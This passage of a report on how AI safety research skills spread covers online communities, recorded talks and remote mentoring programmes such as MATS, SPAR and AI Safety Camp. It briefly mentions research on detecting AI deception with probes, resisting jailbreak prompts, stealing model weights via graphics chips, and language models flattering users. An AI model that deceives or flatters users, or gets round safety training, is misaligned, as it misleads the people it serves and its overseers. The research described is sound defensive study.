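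That second post also explained why the results in Conjecture's charts formed diagonal lines when plotted by dictionary size and by the strength of the penalty for using too many entries. The code divided the penalty by the size of the dictionary, so the right setting changed whenever the size did. A reader might have mistaken this for a finding about the method. Once Riggs and Cunningham removed the division, the diagonals became vertical and one setting worked across a wide range of sizes. Anyone starting a similar project that summer could have saved days by reading this. Researchers tend to leave such details out of finished papers, because once someone has fixed the code there is nothing left to explain.

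Robert Huben had drawn the diagram that showed what the diagonals had in common, and also ran a simulation for the post. Patterns in a small dictionary matched patterns in a larger one either almost exactly or hardly at all, and the simulation showed that the poor matches were no better than chance. That June, Huben used a personal blog, *From AI to ZI*, to publish an explanation of Conjecture's original report and a research update on the two groups of patterns, and within a few months was a co-author.

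*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* came out in September 2023. Huben, Cunningham, Riggs and Aidan Ewart wrote it with Sharkey, whose results they had set out to check. They later presented it at ICLR, one of the main machine learning conferences. In the June post, Riggs and Cunningham had asked for a few thousand dollars to test whether the patterns made sense to people, and had mentioned trying to get help from OpenAI. In the paper, they thank OpenAI for a grant of model credits, and members of its interpretability team for discussing the experiments. The computing power came through EleutherAI.

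The team kept sharing unfinished work afterwards. In *Sparse Autoencoders Future Work*, Logan and Ewart described a training method that they had found effective but left out of the paper, more powerful methods that had failed to train properly, and a measure of interpretability that had not yet produced good results. They pointed readers to an open EleutherAI channel, and one reader replied that they would get in touch there.

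So in less than a year, an outsider with a blog could go from explaining someone else's half-finished result to publishing with the person who produced it. The route depended on more than a chat server, though. Cunningham had also received a lot of help from MATS, and like Collins's laser builders, the team could question someone who had already made the method work. Much of the surviving public record is in LessWrong posts, which don't show how much the team settled in the EleutherAI thread and how much in private. They mention Sharkey's answers and comments but no visits, which suggests that remote contact can be enough when the apparatus is software. The idea might well have spread without any of this, since a researcher at Anthropic had also already repeated the first experiments.

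An older example from EleutherAI, unrelated to alignment, began when someone shared working code for VQGAN-CLIP, a method of making pictures from text. The community then produced many improved variants. Volunteer projects can also fail. According to Phang and colleagues, members who start with enthusiasm often drift away, deliver late or never deliver, and few people post about projects that end this way.

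### Why people hold back

Phang and colleagues argue that an open server makes researchers more willing to share rough work. People associate Discord with gaming, the tone is light, and members mention details of their code, conjectures they can only partly support, and failed experiments. This is plausible, but these members had chosen to join an open laboratory. The same paper compares EleutherAI with two other projects committed to open AI research, whose members apparently still wanted a private place to make mistakes. BigScience used an invite-only Slack. LAION had a public Discord server, but much of its research took place on a second, private one until it was ready to show.

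One reason people hold back ideas from public channels is the fear that someone else will publish first. Anyone can take an idea posted there, and a company or a well-funded university group can often test it faster. EleutherAI's members have responded by writing up findings on their blog and even citing their own tweets to show who had an idea first. They admit that this doesn't always work, but have decided that the benefits of openness outweigh the loss. Sharing openly is a harder choice for a doctoral student who needs the paper to get a job.

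Others stay quiet because of company clearance rules or the fear of speeding up dangerous AI. EleutherAI thinks carefully before releasing a major model, but it cannot check every message that way and relies on its members' judgement. The researchers most worried about speeding up dangerous AI will probably never post. Open channels are therefore better for learning why a training run failed than for learning what a leading laboratory plans to do next. If people share those plans at all, they are more likely to do so in private documents and invite-only channels.

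Researchers can also publish rough work without opening it to conversation. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) is a collection of short notes from the company's interpretability team, some on points too minor to become papers. The team asks readers to treat the results like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. That warning makes it easier to publish results that may turn out to be wrong. But the team chooses what to release, and readers can't interrupt as they could at a meeting.

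### Knowing what to look for

Nearly all of EleutherAI's research discussion takes place in writing, so someone on the other side of the world can read it hours later and search it years later, which they couldn't do with an office conversation. Finding a particular answer is difficult, though, because messages appear in the order people sent them, and Phang and colleagues concede that having few discussion channels leads to cross-talk and chaos. An exchange about one bug may be scattered among other conversations, and a search only helps someone who can guess the words the participants used.

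Newcomers often don't know what to ask about. A server for singular learning theory doesn't help someone who has never heard of the theory, and the researcher in the MATS kitchen hadn't heard of it until a stranger brought it up. In a chat community, newcomers usually have to ask first, and asking a good question takes some knowledge of the subject. The laser builders Collins studied had the same trouble when their hosts volunteered nothing.

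Some people don't find these communities. One independent researcher in London had spent nine months building skills and then months working alone, and had narrowly missed getting jobs at the city's research organisations. The researcher found it hard to know whether to stick with an idea or drop it, and had to be very proactive to get any feedback. Someone recommended a directory of AI safety communities, which the researcher had never seen, and a London Slack group whose invitation link had expired.

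## Can research judgement be learned from recordings and written advice?

The independent researcher in London found it hard to know whether to stick with an idea or drop it, which is a matter of research taste. Rocket, Gil and colleagues give the MATS definition of taste in a report on the programme's summer 2023 round. It covers which first steps to take and when to stop, as well as which assumptions to question and which new hypotheses to consider.

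An expert can show much of their research judgement by thinking aloud as they work. Viewers see what the expert tries first and hear them doubt an assumption or think of a new explanation. Giving up is harder to show. A researcher may drop an experiment during a recording, but people usually abandon a whole project after weeks or months of disappointing results, and nobody films all of that. Researchers also tend to choose the project before recording starts.

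### Talks and interviews

FAR.AI, a research organisation that also runs alignment workshops, puts talks online with transcripts. Evans (2023), in *Out of Context Reasoning in LLMs*, asks whether a language model can combine facts from separate training documents without writing out its reasoning. In one experiment, Owain Evans's group trained models on the facts that a made-up company, Latent AI, makes a chatbot called Pangolin and that Pangolin answers in German. They then asked the models how Latent AI would respond to a question about the weather. A model that had combined the two facts would answer in German.

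Evans told the audience about failures as well as results. The first attempt failed completely, and the method worked only after the group had GPT-4 reword the facts 300 times. In another experiment, models learned that a fictional Daphne Barrington had directed a certain film, but could not name her when asked who directed it. Neither longer training nor different kinds of facts helped. These details would be useful to anyone planning a similar experiment, but listeners don't learn how long the group was stuck or what would have made them give up.

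The transcript also leaves out several audience questions and marks the gaps. Evans answers one of them by saying that a model would probably do a reasonable job, but without the question, readers can't tell which task he means. In *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment research*, the speaker offers to edit out the questions of anyone who doesn't want theirs in the recording. This probably encourages people to speak up, but a good audience question often prompts a speaker to explain a choice.

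FAR.AI's *News* page offers recordings of its 2023 New Orleans workshop to researchers who could not attend, and links to written recaps of later events, including 2026 workshops in London and Seoul. In February 2026 about 25 researchers met in San Francisco to discuss how to detect deception by AI systems, and two months later FAR.AI published what it had learned. The page's summary of a 2024 workshop in Vienna gives the main topics and the keynote speaker, but describes the informal unconference that followed only as further discussion and networking. So outsiders get the prepared talks and the organisers' conclusions, but little of the conversation at the events.

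Long interviews can get closer to a researcher's reasoning because the host can ask why. On AXRP (2023), a podcast about research on AI risk, Daniel Filan questions Neel Nanda about his papers and the prospects for understanding models' internal computations. In The Inside View's *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability*, from the same year, Nanda describes three ways he works. Sometimes he has a guess and looks for evidence to support it. Sometimes a project is going so well that he gets nervous and tries to prove himself wrong. And sometimes he is confused, so he plots things and follows his curiosity until he has something to work with. He considers this last way his most productive, but it is hard to imitate from a description. When the interviewer asked how he studies a model, Nanda recommended watching him do it. He had put seven hours of filmed research on YouTube and had another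 sixteen unreleased.

### Watching someone work

In *Real-Time Research Recording*, Nanda (2022) investigates the small question of whether a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can learn the positions of words without being given them. A transformer processes all the words of a text at once, so developers usually add a signal that marks each word's position. Nanda left out that signal and trained a tiny transformer to name the previous word, a task that requires position information. A model with two layers learned to infer the positions.

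A paper on this would probably give the question, the training method and the evidence. The video also shows Nanda turning a vague question into an experiment, writing the code and choosing which of his usual tools to try. He spends fifteen minutes trying to find out why the model's error keeps jumping during training. He explains his thinking as he goes, including when he is confused, and viewers see how long each step takes.

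The video doesn't mention earlier work that a paper would normally cite. Other people had already found the same effect in several types of model, but Nanda learned this only when someone pointed it out on Twitter. He also warned that he had chosen a small, self-contained question because it would record well, and that he wouldn't have published the video if it had been too messy. So although viewers watch him get stuck for minutes at a time, they don't see a project fail.

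A project on the board game Othello allows a direct comparison with a paper. Other researchers had trained a model to predict legal moves and found that it tracked the board internally, but they needed a fairly complicated probe to read the board state. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) shows that a much simpler probe works if it looks for "my colour" and "opponent's colour" instead of black and white, and that simple arithmetic can then control the model's behaviour. The abstract gives the finding and its uses.

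Nanda got the main results in about 20 hours over two and a half days, and had also turned his notes into a written account of how he did it. He knew nothing about Othello, so he began by playing it, and spent too long on this because he enjoyed it. He expected the model's attention heads, which move information between positions in a sequence, to be the easiest part to understand, but got almost nowhere with them. Then he changed the last move of one game and looked for the parts of the model that reacted. Restoring one neuron's original activity undid 75% of the effect.

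This neuron responded on alternate moves, which suggested to Nanda that the model tracked whose turn it was. Normally he would have checked more neurons first, but he was late for work, so he guessed some settings and started training a probe. The probe worked.

Every part of the MATS definition appears in this account. Nanda took a crude first step, questioned the assumption that the model represents pieces as black or white, came up with a new hypothesis and dropped several lines of work. But he thinks he was lucky, and warns that beginners may get into trouble if they work this fast. A reader can't tell from one successful project which of his hasty decisions were good and which just happened to turn out well.

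### What viewers say they learned

Most of the evidence that people learn judgement this way is testimony. Garrett Baker commented on the 2022 video that it was really helpful and had revealed a mistake in Baker's work. Baker had been multiplying and plotting a network's weights without any theory of what the network was doing, so even when a plot looked interesting, Baker didn't know what to try next. Nanda replied that hypotheses help, but that it can also be right to explore first and form a theory from whatever turns up. Baker could not have got this individual feedback from the video alone. It depended on Nanda reading the comments, of which there were only sixteen.

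Logan Riggs, who later helped to replicate Conjecture's work on sparse autoencoders, watched the video in a group of five. They kept pausing it to predict what would happen next, and asked for a second part. Another viewer ran Nanda's code and found that the model's error jumped because Nanda had written "max" where he needed "min", so the training steps kept getting bigger. Changing that word made the error curve much smoother. These viewers were practising research as well as watching it, but they were probably more motivated than most, and at least one of them was already running experiments.

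Viewing figures are weaker evidence of learned judgement. Nanda told The Inside View that his first video explaining a paper had been watched about 5,000 times, though he wasn't sure of the number. In the video, a three-hour monologue called *A Walkthrough of A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, he says which parts of the paper he considers a waste of time and which he thinks do or don't replicate. Several people told him that the paper had made no sense to them until they heard the walkthrough. They had clearly learned something about the paper, but they might still not have known what to work on next.

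Outsiders have also built on the Othello project. *Othello GPT 1* (2025) describes how one person replicated the earlier work on a smaller board, then spent 16 hours over two days finding new features inside the model. This person may have learned a lot from Nanda's account of his decisions, or may have needed only the papers and the code. Better evidence would come from asking accepted and rejected applicants to programmes like MATS how they had trained, and comparing their answers.

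### Putting the rules into words

In his 2025 series *My Research Process*, Nanda argues that research taste is mostly learned, although talent is also important. By taste he means good judgement in any research decision without an obvious right answer, such as which odd result to pursue or which experiment will settle a question. This judgement depends partly on knowing the field's concepts and open problems, which people can learn from papers and other public material. It also depends on intuition, which develops slowly as a researcher sees the results of many decisions, and on conviction, which keeps people going through setbacks. However, people tend to become confident in their ideas long before the ideas are any good.

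Ethan Perez, a researcher at Anthropic, has written down much of what he expects from the people he supervises. In *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research* (2024), he advises them to reduce uncertainty with as little effort as possible. One message to a chatbot can sometimes show whether an idea is promising, so it is worth sending one before starting a large training run. Experienced researchers often do this without thinking, and a beginner who reads the rule can start the same day. Perez believes most people can get good at what he describes with 6 to 18 months of practice, and he says he was bad at writing experiments quickly even after six months of research.

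This advice has spread widely. One of Perez's fellows used GPT-4 to turn the guide into flashcards. *Tips and Code for Empirical Research Workflows*, by John Hughes and Perez, added the software they use. Hughes had been one of Perez's mentees at MATS, so he was well placed to notice what a newcomer needs. A course run by MAIA, an AI safety group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, spends part of its eighth week on the research process and assigns guides by Perez, Nanda and others.

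A written rule doesn't always make clear when it applies. Nanda passed Hughes and Perez's guide to his own mentees, but warned them that some of it would not carry over to mechanistic interpretability, where an experiment may take minutes or even seconds. People can also agree with a rule and still break it without noticing. In an earlier post in *My Research Process*, Nanda tells researchers to doubt their own results. He admits that this advice is easy to dismiss as obvious, but writes that "insufficient skepticism doesn't feel like insufficient skepticism from the inside."

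Perez's guide also leaves out how to choose a project. He generally chooses the project for new collaborators and judges them mainly on how well they carry it out.

### Whose taste to copy

Perez discusses how he chooses projects in a filmed conversation with Henry Sleight and Mikita Balesni, which they published with a transcript. He sometimes starts from a problem he wants to solve, and sometimes from a result that looks interesting. He once woke up wondering how a model would answer questions about its own situation, so he tried some. After a day of experiments like this, he writes up what he found and why it might matter, then asks colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere what they think to help him decide whether to continue. He warns that starting from interesting results is likely to work less well for junior researchers unless a mentor can tell them whether the general direction is good.

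In a comment on the transcript, one reader objected that Perez was not someone to imitate when choosing projects. The reader argued that pursuing whatever is quick to test and widely discussed would produce papers, but mostly ones that somebody else would have written anyway. Perez replied that part of the disagreement was probably over whether alignment is held back more by a lack of ideas or by a lack of people carrying them out. This exchange is useful to an experienced researcher, but a beginner would already need some taste to decide who was right. Someone who watched only the video would not know about the exchange.

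Advice about what to work on also goes out of date. By 2025 Nanda was telling newcomers not to study toy models trained on simple algorithmic tasks, a type of project he had done himself and helped make popular. He also thought the fashion for small improvements to sparse autoencoders was ending. A viewer could still learn how to design an experiment from his 2022 video, but might get the wrong idea of which questions are worth asking.

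Even practical tips are changing as AI agents take over more of the coding. One commenter on Perez's guide suggested that anyone with an agent can now test ideas quickly, so the hard part is keeping a project headed in the right direction. *Tips on Leveraging AI for Empirical Research* describes habits its author developed mostly by trial and error with one model, Claude Opus 4.8, and warns that they may not suit later models.

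### Feedback on one's own choices

Nanda thinks taste is one of the hardest research skills to learn because feedback is so slow. It can take months to find out whether an idea was any good, so even a full-time researcher gets few chances to learn. Someone who chooses the wrong problem may not find out for a year, but someone who designs an experiment or reads a graph badly often finds out within days. Written advice like Nanda's and Perez's can still help with decisions that get quick feedback, because a person working alone can try a rule from a guide and see whether it works.

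Written advice also covers the slow decisions. Nanda suggests asking how surprising it would be to spend a month on a project and find nothing interesting. That is a good question, but answering it well takes the judgement the beginner is trying to acquire.

A mentor can speed this up by telling someone in a minute that an idea is unlikely to work. Nanda compares a mentor's answers to the labelled examples that developers use to train a model. Papers are also examples, but biased ones, because failures rarely get published. He advises readers to stop after the introduction and predict the methods and results. Riggs's group did much the same with the video. This gives people quick feedback on how well they predict someone else's decisions, but not on whether their own research questions are any good.

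Language models can now give some of this feedback. In 2025 Nanda recommended that researchers ask models to criticise their work and pretend that someone else had written it, because models tended to flatter the user. He wasn't confident that they would find the flaws in an argument. Models have improved a lot since then, so they may be more useful critics now.

A 2023 evaluation of MATS suggests that some parts of research taste can improve within weeks when an expert responds to a person's own decisions. After a research phase of about eight weeks, participants rated the improvement in their ability to adjust the direction of their research at 7 out of 10 on average, according to Rocket and colleagues, and 61% said that at least half the programme's value came from their mentor. These are participants' own ratings, and 50 of the 60 had worked in person. Nanda suggests that people with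 a mentor score their own research ideas out of ten, ask the mentor to score them too, and discuss the biggest differences.

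## How well does research under a remote mentor work?

Most of the MATS participants who reported better research taste had worked in person, so their ratings are weak evidence about mentoring by video call. Other programmes have run projects entirely online since 2020, and a few have checked what their participants went on to do. The amount of time a newcomer gets with an experienced person varies widely between these programmes, and it seems to matter more than whether the two share an office.

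### Who guides the newcomer

The lightest format pairs one newcomer with one mentor. Marius Hobbhahn, who now heads Apollo Research, started a pilot of AI Safety Mentors and Mentees in June 2022 with five mentors and 10 to 15 mentees. Most mentees were studying for a master's or doctorate in a technical subject while they took part. Hobbhahn's *Announcing AI safety Mentors and Mentees* (2022) sets out the default plan. On the first call, mentor and mentee make a reading list, mostly from the curriculum of the Cambridge alignment course. The mentee then reads and writes summaries alone, brings questions to a meeting every two weeks, and finishes with a small project, such as a plain explanation of a favourite paper. On the last call, they discuss what the mentee should apply for next.

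This is guided study more than research. The mentee talks to the mentor for three to eleven hours in total over three to five months. The mentor needs a decent overview of the field but doesn't have to be senior, and Hobbhahn thought doctoral students would do well. Mentees had to have at least five hours a week free, because all five mentors agreed the meetings weren't worthwhile otherwise. Hobbhahn paid most people in the pilot but came to think the money had led some to overstate how much time they had, so he made the programme unpaid by default.

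In SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, newcomers join a mentor's research project for three months, working 5 to 20 hours a week. They don't need any research experience. SPAR offered 46 projects in spring 2025 and more than 130 a year later, the largest round of any AI safety research fellowship up to then. In that round, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wanted help working out how to monitor AI chip production under an international agreement. Another, at the UK AI Security Institute, wanted to test a new way of training models not to flatter users and to resist prompts that bypass their safety training.

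Some SPAR mentors are fairly junior. SPAR typically looks for mentors with the research experience of a late-stage doctoral student or someone who has completed MATS. In autumn 2025 it also accepted mentors who had never supervised anyone, and gave them guidance. Mentors could see who had applied to their project before deciding whether to run it.

In AI Safety Camp's early years, applicants formed teams, chose a project and got advice from a more experienced researcher. Now a project lead proposes the project, recruits the team and works alongside it, so the camp no longer depends on finding a mentor for each team. For 2026, the camp asked leads of research projects to have some research experience, such as a year of a doctorate or an earlier camp. The organisers promised everyone who applied to lead on time at least one call about their plan, and judged the improved plan instead of the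 first draft.

| Programme | Length | Who guides the newcomer | That person's time | How newcomers get in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentors and Mentees, 2022 | 3–5 months | A mentor | 30–60 minutes every two weeks | Personal contacts at first, then a form |
| SPAR, spring 2026 | 3 months | A mentor with a project | 2–10 hours a week | The mentor chooses |
| AI Safety Camp, 2026 | 3 months | A project lead | At least 10 hours a week | The lead chooses |

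A SPAR mentor may know much more than a camp project lead but have less time to give, perhaps only two hours a week for the whole team.

### What a few hours with a mentor can do

A mentor who talks to someone for half an hour every two weeks can't follow their work closely, but some of Hobbhahn's mentors were surprised by how much these chats helped. A mentor can name a paper or research group that a newcomer wouldn't know to look for, and can introduce them to researchers they would be nervous about writing to. After a few months, the mentor also knows the person well enough to give a reference.

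The evidence for larger benefits is thin. Only three mentees had finished or nearly finished when Hobbhahn wrote up the pilot, and each had put in 50 to 100 hours. They estimated that the programme had raised their chances of getting deeper into AI safety by 15, 20 and 30 percentage points, and that it had sped up their doing so by 0, 3 and 10 months. People find it hard to judge what they would have done otherwise. Most pairs had also met through personal connections, so those mentees already had some access to the field. Hobbhahn thought this unfair and opened applications to everyone.

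Still, the programme took little of the mentors' time. Hobbhahn thought that 5 to 15 hours of a mentor's time would be worthwhile if they raised one person's chance of a full-time career in the field by ten percentage points. Three of the five mentors thought the programme had been worth their time, and the other two weren't sure.

Mentors on early AI Safety Camp teams also often gave little time. In 2022 an independent alignment researcher interviewed a sample of the camp's participants and mentors and was surprised by how little the participants had got from their mentors. Most mentors did not spend much time with their teams. In those cases the team made the decisions, while the mentor offered occasional advice and proofread the final report.

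People tended to think they would prefer working remotely, though the interviewer had also expected them to mind it. They had not tried both remote and in-person work, so this mainly shows that they were content with what they had. The camp ran many machine learning projects, and the interviewer acknowledged that other kinds of research might benefit more from meeting in person.

MATS participants get more of a mentor's time and value it more. Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues evaluated the winter 2023–24 round, which had 63 participants. The median participant's mentor spent two hours a week communicating with them, or about 20 hours over the ten-week main phase. Participants rated their mentors 8.1 out of 10 on average, and 38% called mentorship the most valuable part of the programme.

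All but five of the 63 spent at least part of the programme in person, so the setting may have contributed to these ratings. Two participants with remote mentors had very different experiences. One met the mentor for only 20 to 30 minutes a week towards the end, got almost no help with the project on Slack, and considered the mentoring a small part of the programme's value. The other praised the mentor's "research instinct" and said that talking ideas through with him "in the room (virtually)" had been a huge help. The first participant's problem was too little contact with the mentor, which can also happen in an office.

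MATS also uses research managers to make busy or distant mentors more useful. The managers meet each participant every week, ask how the project is going and what is holding it up, and send the mentor notes. Perez, who tried this first, found that the notes gave him almost all the value of his own one-to-one check-ins. According to Rocket and colleagues, participants are sometimes reluctant to tell mentors about problems, because mentors help decide whether they can stay on. They may find it easier to tell a manager. At MATS the managers could also support participants in person when their mentors were elsewhere, but most of the managers' work would be just as effective by video call.

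### What became of the camp's participants

The best figures on a remote research programme come from Arb Research, a consultancy that AI Safety Camp's organisers commissioned to assess the camp. Arb looked up 101 people who had taken part in the fourth, fifth and sixth camps, which were all held online. It found that 21 of them had published nothing on AI or AI safety before the camp but had published something since, not counting the camp project or any work that followed from it.

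Some of the 21 would have become researchers anyway, so Arb removed those who already had research experience in AI or a related field. That left eight people, or 7.9%, whose careers had plausibly turned towards AI safety after the camp. Overall, Arb estimates that 5 to 10% of participants become AI safety researchers and would not otherwise have joined the field. It gives this estimate a 70% chance of being right if the camp carries on as it was.

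That is close to the 6% of BlueDot's 2022 students who probably would not have been in the field without its course, but the agreement may be a coincidence, because BlueDot's organisers compared people's old career plans with their later jobs, while Arb looked at publications. Arb's method misses anyone who became an engineer or started an organisation without publishing, as well as experienced machine learning researchers whom the camp persuaded to switch to safety. On the other hand, many of the camp's participants had already been thinking about alignment for a year or more, so some of the eight may have entered the field anyway.

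Several programmes may also have helped the same person. Arb gives Fabien Roger, who went on to work at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, as representative of the eight. But Wache's *AI Safety Mentors and Mentees Program* (2023), a LessWrong page of posts connected with Hobbhahn's programme, includes three by Roger. Both programmes may deserve some credit, but a donor who added up the two programmes' successes would count Roger twice.

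Arb also surveyed people from every camp, including the early in-person ones, and got 24 replies, about a tenth of all participants. Four said the camp had been pivotal in getting them to start alignment research. Another eight said it had nudged them in a direction they were already going. If the camp made no difference to anyone who didn't reply, it was pivotal for only 1.6% of participants. Arb considered this too pessimistic, and preferred the figure from tracking careers because people with strong feelings about a programme are more likely to answer a survey about it.

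A virtual camp costs little to run. The organisers of one camp budgeted $2,000 for software and $56,000 to pay two people for four months, with nothing for venues or flights. Arb put the cost of each additional researcher at roughly $12,000 to $30,000, or as much as $60,000 on its most pessimistic assumptions. By comparison, it found that grants for people to build their skills in AI safety came to about $53,000 a year. Even at $60,000, the camp looks like reasonable value if those researchers are any good, but Arb did not try to assess their quality.

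Arb has some ties to the camp. *11th edition of AI Safety Camp*, a funding appeal by Ellen, one of the camp's organisers, lists Arb among the organisations that grew out of conversations there. Arb also names one of its co-founders, Gavin Leech, as a typical researcher the camp produced. But Arb discloses that it was commissioned, and its decision to cut 21 people down to eight suggests that it was trying to be fair.

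Before Arb's assessment came out, the camp's organisers said it would compare the impact of virtual and in-person camps, which they wanted to know to help them decide whether to bring back the in-person version. The published assessment doesn't make this comparison. Arb tracked people from virtual camps partly so that differences in location wouldn't affect the results, and it didn't break down the survey answers by format.

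Comparing the last camp before the move online with the first one after it would mostly have reflected how tired and rushed the organisers were, rather than the effect of the format. Ellen considers these two camps, the third and fourth, the weakest. The third took place in a Spanish hotel while Ellen was burned out, and the fourth had to move online in a hurry when the pandemic began. Both had very little money.

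### What the teams produced

More recent camps have published what each team did. The organisers of the January to April 2025 camp received 405 applications for 32 projects. AI Safety Camp (2025) lists the results by project, and they vary a great deal.

One team of four part-time volunteers tested whether simple probes of a model's internal activity could detect deception. By mid-February, after about six weeks, they had a workshop submission showing that the probes did about as well as asking a language model to judge the text. Apollo Research reached a similar result at around the same time, so the volunteers had picked a question that professionals also thought worth asking.

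Other teams made less progress. One tried to work out what sparse autoencoders leave out when they rebuild a model's activity. It got stuck while training a more complicated tool, and proposed a specific way for others to continue. Its second line of work was inconclusive. Another project, on how models process series of numbers, had 23 members and reported only preliminary results. A lead with ten hours a week could give each member less than half an hour, even if they did no research of their own.

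Abram Demski, an alignment theorist, gave his four students much more attention. He presented a talk on his research agenda nearly every week and met each student one to one most weeks. All four helped revise the paper setting out his approach, and two became co-authors. Two of the students were still meeting him regularly when the camp published its results. He recorded the talks and planned to put them on YouTube, where they may reach many more people, but viewers won't get the weekly conversation about their own ideas.

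SPAR makes larger claims and gives fewer details. Its home page, *Research program for AI risks*, says that most projects lead to published papers or preprints with mentees as co-authors. It also says that the main machine learning conferences have accepted some of this work and that some mentees have received full-time job offers, but it doesn't give the number of papers or offers. Anyone can post a preprint, so some of the papers may be weak. Mentors also propose the projects and bring the expertise, so a good paper doesn't show how much the mentees contributed.

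Outsiders can look at some of the work. In May 2025, SPAR held a public virtual demo day where more than 160 researchers were due to present over 45 projects (SPAR, 2025). That is about three or four people per project, few enough for a mentor to know them all. The projects included ways of stealing a model's weights through its graphics chips and a review of AI development in China.

### Five weeks apart and one together

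Some programmes work partly online and partly in person, so their organisers have to decide what to save for the in-person part. In summer 2025 two students at Aalto University ran the Finnish Alignment Engineering Bootcamp. About 80 people applied. After interviews and a coding test, the organisers made 13 offers, and the final cohort was 12. The participants spent five weeks working from home on ARENA, a demanding programming course in technical AI safety, and then a week together in Finland on research projects.

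The organisers couldn't afford to bring people together for more than a week. ARENA's exercises suited home study because they have clear objectives. The organisers kept the open-ended research for the week in person because they believed that sharing a space had huge benefits and that nothing could replace working on an open-ended project.

Other programmes that use ARENA had found pair programming, where two people work on the same code together, very helpful. The Finnish organisers encouraged it, offered to match people up and provided a virtual office in Gather Town, where users move characters around a map and talk to whoever is nearby. But participants worked together only a few times. They barely knew one another, and they reached the same exercise on different days because of time differences of up to 16 hours and because about half were studying part-time.

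The organisers blamed themselves for that last problem. They had introduced everyone at the start but then dropped their ideas for social events, thinking that people who had studied on a screen for eight hours wouldn't want to spend the evening on one. About halfway through, participants asked for regular coffee chats. The organisers set some up but didn't promote them much, and the chats soon stopped. The organisers later thought that regular social events from the first week would probably have led to more collaboration.

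The organisers handled time zones better for talks by outside speakers, which they wanted everyone to attend. They asked people in the most extreme time zones whether they would rather get up early or stay up late, and scheduled the talks around their answers. That can work for an occasional talk, but few people would keep such hours every day to work with a partner. One organiser was available in Gather Town for three or four hours a day to answer questions, and participants also got a lot of help from language models.

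The same organiser kept in regular contact with everyone and found that several people were very stressed, though they noticeably relaxed after a short chat. In some cases the organiser reduced the agreed workload, reasoning that doing less was much better than dropping out. A teacher in an office might have noticed that someone looked unhappy, but online the organiser had to ask. Partway through, the organisers added a weekly anonymous survey because one-to-one conversations can give a biased picture of how things are going.

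On the last day of the remote phase, participants pitched project ideas and formed groups. The organisers had recommended teaming up, but only three pairs formed, probably in part because participants barely knew each other. Some said afterwards that it would probably have been nicer to work with others. During the project week, both organisers were available in person from nine to five, and participants gave ten presentations on the Friday.

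About half of the bootcamp's 12 participants were working in AI safety when the organisers wrote it up, some full-time and others part-time or still exploring roles. That is a high share, but the organisers had chosen people partly for their commitment and had asked in interviews whether they would pay for their own flights.

The projects at SPAR and AI Safety Camp show that people can do open-ended research without ever meeting in person. This is harder in a one-week project, because someone who gets stuck and waits a day for an answer loses a fifth of the working week. The same delay hardly matters in a three-month project. The Finnish organisers were probably right to bring people together for such a short project.

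### A remote month before Berkeley

Remote pair programming worked much better in the online training that Nanda ran for MATS at the end of 2023. He accepted 30 people for about five weeks. During the first three weeks they watched him do research live, brainstormed open problems, attended lectures and reading groups, and did a lot of pair programming. They then spent two weeks on a research sprint in pairs. Nanda chose ten of them for the research phase in Berkeley, based mainly on the sprint, and the successful pairs continued their projects there.

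These participants had strong reasons to work together. Everyone needed a partner for the sprint, and a place in Berkeley depended on what the pair produced. In Finland, working with someone was optional and often inconvenient. Another 14 people audited Nanda's training, knowing they could not go on to Berkeley. They were also free to do the sprint, but as far as Rocket and colleagues knew, none completed it.

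The training was useful to some of the people Nanda turned down. Jay Bailey, who took part a year earlier and didn't get a place, found it a good way to test whether interpretability was the right field for him, and left with firmer plans. The training also let Nanda see how people worked before MATS paid for them to spend ten weeks in Berkeley, since a video call is enough to judge a two-week project.

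MATS wanted people in Berkeley largely because it is easy to meet other researchers there. It then accepted 36 people from that round into an extension phase, and about a third of them continued remotely, with less frequent mentoring. This fits Collins and colleagues' argument that remote communication works well after people have built trust in person.

The Cambridge AI Safety Hub also puts the in-person part first. Participants in its 2025 mentorship programme spent an intensive week in Cambridge in July and then worked remotely for 8 to 15 or more hours a week until late September. An opening week like this would have helped the Finnish participants get to know one another, but they would have had to do their projects from home or start them before learning the skills.

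### Craft, taste and contacts

Remote mentors passed on technical skills best. People in these programmes write code and run experiments for months, and someone can check their work over a call or by reading the code. The Finnish participants rated their own skills higher at the end than at the start. In Arb Research's survey, 14 of the 20 people who answered the question had listed their camp work on later applications, presumably because they thought it showed what they could do. The 2025 deception project is better evidence than either, because other people can read the results. However, many participants arrive with strong technical backgrounds, and a paper doesn't show which skills its authors learned in the programme.

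Remote programmes give most newcomers less practice in research taste. The mentor at SPAR, or the lead at AI Safety Camp, has usually chosen the question before newcomers arrive. Team members can still learn from smaller decisions, such as which experiment to run next, especially if someone explains the reasons. But three months is too short to find out whether most research ideas were good. The 2022 interviews also suggested that the camp's length pushed teams towards easier projects. Participants were more interested in finishing something they could be proud of than in being ambitious.

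Project leads get more practice because they choose a question, defend it to the organisers and then work on it for three months. Chris Leong led a project on using AI to give wise advice and realised during it that the original plan was too narrow and that other methods deserved attention. Tristan Williams, another lead, probably lacked the experience to run a SPAR project, but the camp judged the application largely on the idea.

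This also means that new team members may learn from someone whose taste is still poor. Leong thinks that AI Safety Camp should reject more projects, because newcomers can't yet judge which directions are worth pursuing. Linda Linsefors, then one of the organisers, replied that the camp already required a sensible account of how each project would help. The camp seems to have since moved somewhat towards Leong's view. For its twelfth edition, it plans to examine the assumptions behind each project more rigorously, partly to help participants develop stronger research intuitions.

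Even at MATS, people reported only modest gains in taste. In the winter 2023–24 round, they rated their own taste out of 10 at the start and the end. A 5 meant they could tell when they were stuck but not necessarily find a better direction, and an 8 meant they could usually find good directions on their own. Ratings rose by 1.35 points on average, slightly less than for technical skill and well below the 1.93 points for knowledge of what the main alignment organisations were working on. Nearly all of them had spent time in Berkeley and had regular contact with a mentor. Someone who gets half an hour with a mentor every two weeks will probably learn less, though a remote student with a mentor as attentive as Demski might do just as well.

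Remote projects produced a few good contacts per person. The median respondent to Arb's survey had been in touch with five people from the camp since it ended, and would feel comfortable contacting five. Those figures include people who attended the early in-person camps. MATS participants also gained a median of five professional contacts, but MATS asked about professionals anywhere in the field, whereas many people at a camp are newcomers. The few MATS participants who worked remotely gained fewer contacts than the rest, which Rocket and colleagues attribute partly to missing the networking events.

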